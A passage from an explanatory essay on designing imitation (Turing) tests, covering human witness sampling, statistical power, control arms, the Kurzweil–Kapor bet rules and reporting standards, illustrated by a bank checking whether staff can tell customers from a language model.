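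The paired format also makes it harder to assess these judges as detectors. Because the judge must always call one witness human and the other a machine, its accuracy doesn't show how often it would mistake a person for a machine if it saw only that person's conversation. When GPTZero labeled conversations individually, its accuracy was 77%, but the researchers don't say how many of the errors were false positives.

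The false-positive rate can be high when models judge single transcripts. In the 2024 study of displaced and inverted tests, GPT-4 judged real people to be human only 35% of the time, a false-positive rate of 65%. Current models are much better judges, but a high score on pairs doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate.

This research also suggests that the similarity between judge and witness matters. In the 2024 study, students read conversations with volunteers from social media and wrongly judged 42% of the human witnesses to be machines. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the experiment with students who read conversations with other students, and they misjudged 27% of the human witnesses. Overall, these readers were right 60% of the time, not significantly below the 64% accuracy of the students who had asked the questions. Perhaps students recognise other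 students more easily, but the machine witnesses had also changed between the two studies.

Software can also learn the habits of a particular group of witnesses. *Inverse Turing Bench* trained a small language model on some of the pairs, and it identified the human in 78% of the others, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did without that training. The small model presumably learned something about the machines, but it may also have learned how students and crowd workers type when they are trying to seem human. A developer who tuned a judge on these transcripts could raise its score without making it any less likely to mistake a pensioner or a nurse for a chatbot.

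## Designs that state and test the comparison

An evaluator can guard against such errors by deciding whom the result is about before recruiting anyone. Suppose a bank wants to know whether the staff who answer its online chat could tell a customer from a language model posing as one. If they couldn't, the bank would add an identity check. The reference population is the people who use the chat, so the human witnesses should be a sample of them, including pensioners, people writing in a second language and people who send very short messages. The judges should be the bank's chat staff, and the conversations should last about as long as real ones.

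*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every study state the population, task, setting and AI system to which its findings apply. The guidelines are for experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, but this advice applies equally well to imitation tests.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten mental abilities and comparing them with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They reason that real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, and often through schooling. This sample is sensible for measuring ability, but the bank would need a different one, because customers who left school early may be the ones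 its staff mistake for machines.

Leaving out human witnesses doesn't remove the human baseline. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that a test in which the judge talks only to a machine still has an implicit control group. An ordinary person having a friendly chat compares the machine with other ordinary people, while an AI expert probing for weaknesses compares it with an ideally intelligent human. The same chatbot could therefore pass with the first judge and fail with the second.

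### The rules of a bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gives the rules, which specify much of the comparison in advance.

A committee of three appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom Kurzweil calls "foils". Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or name someone who does, and they choose the third member together, so neither side can pick the humans alone. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. The foils can't use machine intelligence to enhance their own, which today would rule out consulting a chatbot.

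Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The foils must respond in as human a way as possible. All four candidates may invent a life history, so a persona prompt would be allowed.

Each judge then labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. The ranking requirement prevents the computer from passing just because one foil is dull.

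The rules are much vaguer about who the foils should be. They leave the choice to the committee's best judgement, so either three professors or three teenagers would satisfy them.

With only three judges and three foils, the result also depends a lot on luck. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the foils at all, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer would then pass a trial 56% of the time (more than half because ties in median rank count in its favour). The general rules don't say how many trials it has to pass. If the trials were independent, its chance of winning would be about 18% if it had to pass all three, 59% if it needed two and 92% if it needed one. A machine exactly as human-like as the foils could therefore be very likely to win or to lose, depending on how many passes the committee decides to require. Kurzweil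 can also call for several sessions before the deadline, which gives a machine more chances to pass by luck.

The bet still appears to be open. In an interview reproduced in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil said that some people already thought language models could pass, and that he expected everyone to agree by 2029. The 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85%.

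Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, so their experiments don't settle the question. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that brief exchanges can't expose weaknesses such as a loss of coherence over a long conversation. Two-hour interviews would largely meet that objection, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more. Longer interviews would also give judges time to question why a witness who claims to be a shy teenager never writes more than four words.

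### Ten witnesses and a thousand verdicts

Collecting more verdicts can't make up for having too few human witnesses. Suppose the bank collects 1,000 verdicts on human witnesses in a two-party test, but only ten customers serve as witnesses, so each receives 100 verdicts. If one of them happens to write like a machine, that affects 100 verdicts.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much this matters. It is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between witnesses. With n judgements in total and m per witness,

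equivalent number of independent judgements = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. For a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 5.2. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 points either side of the estimate, compared with 3 in a calculation that treats the judgements as independent.

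A correlation of ρ = 0.1 implies that individual witnesses' pass rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Some people would pass a third of the time and others two thirds, which seems plausible for strangers typing to each other. The table keeps ρ at 0.1 and varies the design.

| Judgements | Human witnesses | Equivalent independent judgements | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
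| 1,000 | 10 | 92 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 345 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 526 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 125 | 227 | 3.3 |

The bank would learn more from 250 judgements of 125 customers than from 1,000 judgements of ten customers. Even 10,000 judgements of the same ten would only reduce the standard error from 5.2 to 5.0. With a single witness, like the physicist in Collins's first test, an evaluator can't estimate how much people differ.

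An analysis should allow for repeated verdicts by the same judge as well as repeated verdicts on the same witness, because a suspicious judge calls many witnesses machines. A small pilot in which several judges each meet the same witnesses can provide an estimate of ρ.

Some researchers keep recruiting until the baseline stops changing. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether simulated people give consistent answers under questioning, recruited human participants in five waves. The total grew from 20 to 63 over two weeks, and the researchers stopped because none of their comparisons between sample sizes showed a significant difference. This is better than picking a number arbitrarily, but each sample included everyone from the earlier ones. Adding ten people to 53 can hardly move an average, so the lack of significant change is weak evidence of stability. It would be safer to decide beforehand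 how narrow the confidence interval has to be.

Participants in *PICon* also recruited people they knew, and the sample leaned towards Koreans, as the researchers acknowledge. Recruiting more people through the same networks would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have described the wrong population.

### Controls for rival explanations

Once the bank has enough witnesses, it still needs to know why its staff succeed or fail. Extra groups of games, called *control arms*, can help.

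| Control arm | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Two people from the same group | The machine's win rate is within the range of ordinary people |
| Two people from different groups | Judges find one group more human than another |
| A human impersonator | The role is hard to imitate, even for a person |
| A weak machine | Judges are guessing or not paying attention |
| Every group of judges with every group of witnesses | The judges' skill, the witnesses' behaviour or their shared knowledge caused a difference between groups |

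The first arm would test Jones and Bergen's suggestion that some people seem more human than others. Every game they ran included a machine, so this arm would pair humans with other humans. If a fair number of people won 73% of their games, GPT-4.5's 73% would look less unusual. Each person would have to play many games, since a win rate from 20 games has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

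In games between two humans, the judge expects a machine but there isn't one. Researchers can mislead the judges and explain afterwards, or warn them that some games have no machine. A warning is more honest but may make judges less suspicious than they are in the other games.

The most useful control for the bank is probably the human impersonator. If people hired to pose as customers fool the staff as often as the model does, the bank has a problem with fraud in general. Training staff to recognise a chatbot's style wouldn't solve it, but an identity check might.

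Jones and Bergen's crowd workers could spot a weak machine, ELIZA, but they might not have noticed a smaller difference. An evaluator can make the check stricter by adding a machine with a known, modest flaw. For example, the bank could use the same language model with one change, such as forgetting the customer's name after ten minutes. If staff can't distinguish even this flawed version from a real customer, their failure to identify the normal model is only weak evidence that it imitates customers well.

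Pairing judges from each group with witnesses from every group would resolve the confounded comparison between students and crowd workers, and the method works for any set of groups. Detecting a 20-point difference in that comparison takes about 95 games per combination. At that rate, two groups require 380 games, three require 855 and four require 1,520. An evaluator with a limited budget could include only the two groups most likely to differ.

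Another option is to use better judges. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a first phase to find people who are good at telling humans from machines, and a second in which only those people judge the chatbots. A machine would then be less likely to pass just because a judge overlooked something. But the first phase has to be long enough to distinguish skill from luck. If 100 people judged ten games each by tossing a coin, five or six of them would get at least eight right and look like experts. The judges' skill may also be specific to the witnesses they practised on, so the bank should select its judges using conversations with customers.

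### Results for each group

The bank should report how often its staff mistake customers for machines, both on average and for each group of customers. It should also report the worst result, which depends on the decision being made. A bank worried about fraud should look for the customers its staff find hardest to tell from the model. A company claiming that its model talks like everyone should report the group that judges could most easily tell apart from the model.

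The worst group tends to look worse than it is, because part of its result is bad luck. Suppose judges are guessing in all ten groups and each estimate of their accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates would still average about 58%. An evaluator who finds an outlier should therefore test that group again with new people.

Evaluators also need to set the margin for an equivalence test before anyone sees the data, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough to show equivalence. If staff who were right 60% of the time would be no use for catching fraud, the bank could set its margin at 10 percentage points either side of 50%.

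Showing equivalence in every group takes more data than showing it on average. About 215 verdicts give one group an 80% chance of success, but if each of four groups supplies that many, the chance that all four succeed is 41%. To raise that chance to 80%, the bank would need about 320 verdicts per group, or 1,280 altogether, and more if witnesses or judges took part repeatedly.

Burnell and colleagues would also place an AI system on the distribution of human scores by calculating the percentage of people it outperforms. The equivalent in an imitation test is to compare the machine's pass rate with those of individual human witnesses. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to use many witnesses and judge each one only a few times. With ten judgements each, chance alone would spread the witnesses' pass rates by about 15 points, nearly as much as the real differences between them in the bank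 example. A statistical model can separate chance from real differences, but a simple chart of the pass rates would make the witnesses look more varied than they are.

### What published guidance covers

Most advice on human baselines is for performance tests, not imitation tests. It exists because researchers often report these baselines badly. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit for the humans.

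Kang and colleagues then showed how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group's score and 6 beat the second's.

The published human accuracy on the V* benchmark was 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached at most 61%, even with only two answers to choose from. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used a sample of 96 questions. They suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen, so people who could zoom in might have done much better.

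*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and what resources they could use. Evaluators who use no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they covered many of its items inconsistently.

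These items carry over to imitation tests, but some need changing.

| Item | Performance test | Imitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Describe the people who answered | Describe the witnesses and the judges separately |
| Instructions | Give people and machines the same ones | Publish both sets, since only the machine has to pretend |
| Tools | Allow both sides the same ones | Keep human witnesses from using chatbots |
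| Payment | Reward correct answers | Reward human witnesses when judges recognise them |
| Careless participants | Exclude them | Report results with and without them |
| Score | Higher is better | Closer to the human range is better |

Excluding careless participants is the hardest of these to apply to imitation tests. In a performance test, someone who clicks through without reading reveals nothing about what people can do. In an imitation test, though, carelessness may be part of how the reference population behaves. The bank's customers send half-finished messages while watching television, and the evaluator should keep those messages. A crowd worker who is bored with the experiment is different, because the study caused the boredom. The evaluator often can't tell which kind of carelessness a witness shows, and so should report results both with and without the careless witnesses.

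### Costs and objections

Good human baselines cost money, though not always much. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each received $70 for up to five hours of work, for a total of $2,520. Jones and Bergen paid their 158 crowd workers about $2,170 in total. One session of the Kurzweil bet would need at least 72 hours from judges and 54 from foils. At Jones and Bergen's hourly rate, that would cost about $2,080, although a committee would probably want to pay experts more.

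These are small sums for a company that develops language models, but they could be an obstacle for a student. Organising the test may be harder than paying for it. In a live crossed test, judges from one group and witnesses from another have to be online at the same time, and people drop out. Researchers who can't manage this can have the second group judge finished transcripts, but those judges then can't ask their own questions.

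Some populations are too small for a large sample. A branch of physics may have only a few dozen specialists, and detailed results could reveal who they are. If most of them take part, the evaluator has less need to generalise because the sample is nearly the whole population. Otherwise, it is better to publish the result as a case study with a wide margin of error than to enlarge the sample with students.

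A deeper objection is that no population is neutral. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents reproduce the results of psychology experiments, relies on 12 original studies from 1946 to 2007. Nearly all their participants were Western university students, and the added replications were also mostly Western. *HumanStudy-Bench* warns against treating agreement with these results as agreement with humanity. Even a perfectly representative sample of the world's adults would reflect a choice, since it would weight groups by size and leave out children, and it would be useless to the bank. This objection rules out any claim to have measured similarity to humans in general, but not claims about a named population.

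Other critics would give up imitation tests altogether. *Learning to Play* (2026) objects that the Turing test discourages very intelligent behaviour. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that rejects judging AI's progress by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

The critics are right that someone who wants to know whether a model can diagnose illness or prove theorems should test it on diagnoses or theorems. But an evaluator who wants to call the result "better than humans" still faces the problem of the human baseline, as Kang and colleagues' experiment shows. And for the bank, the ability in question is passing as a customer, so an imitation test measures it directly.
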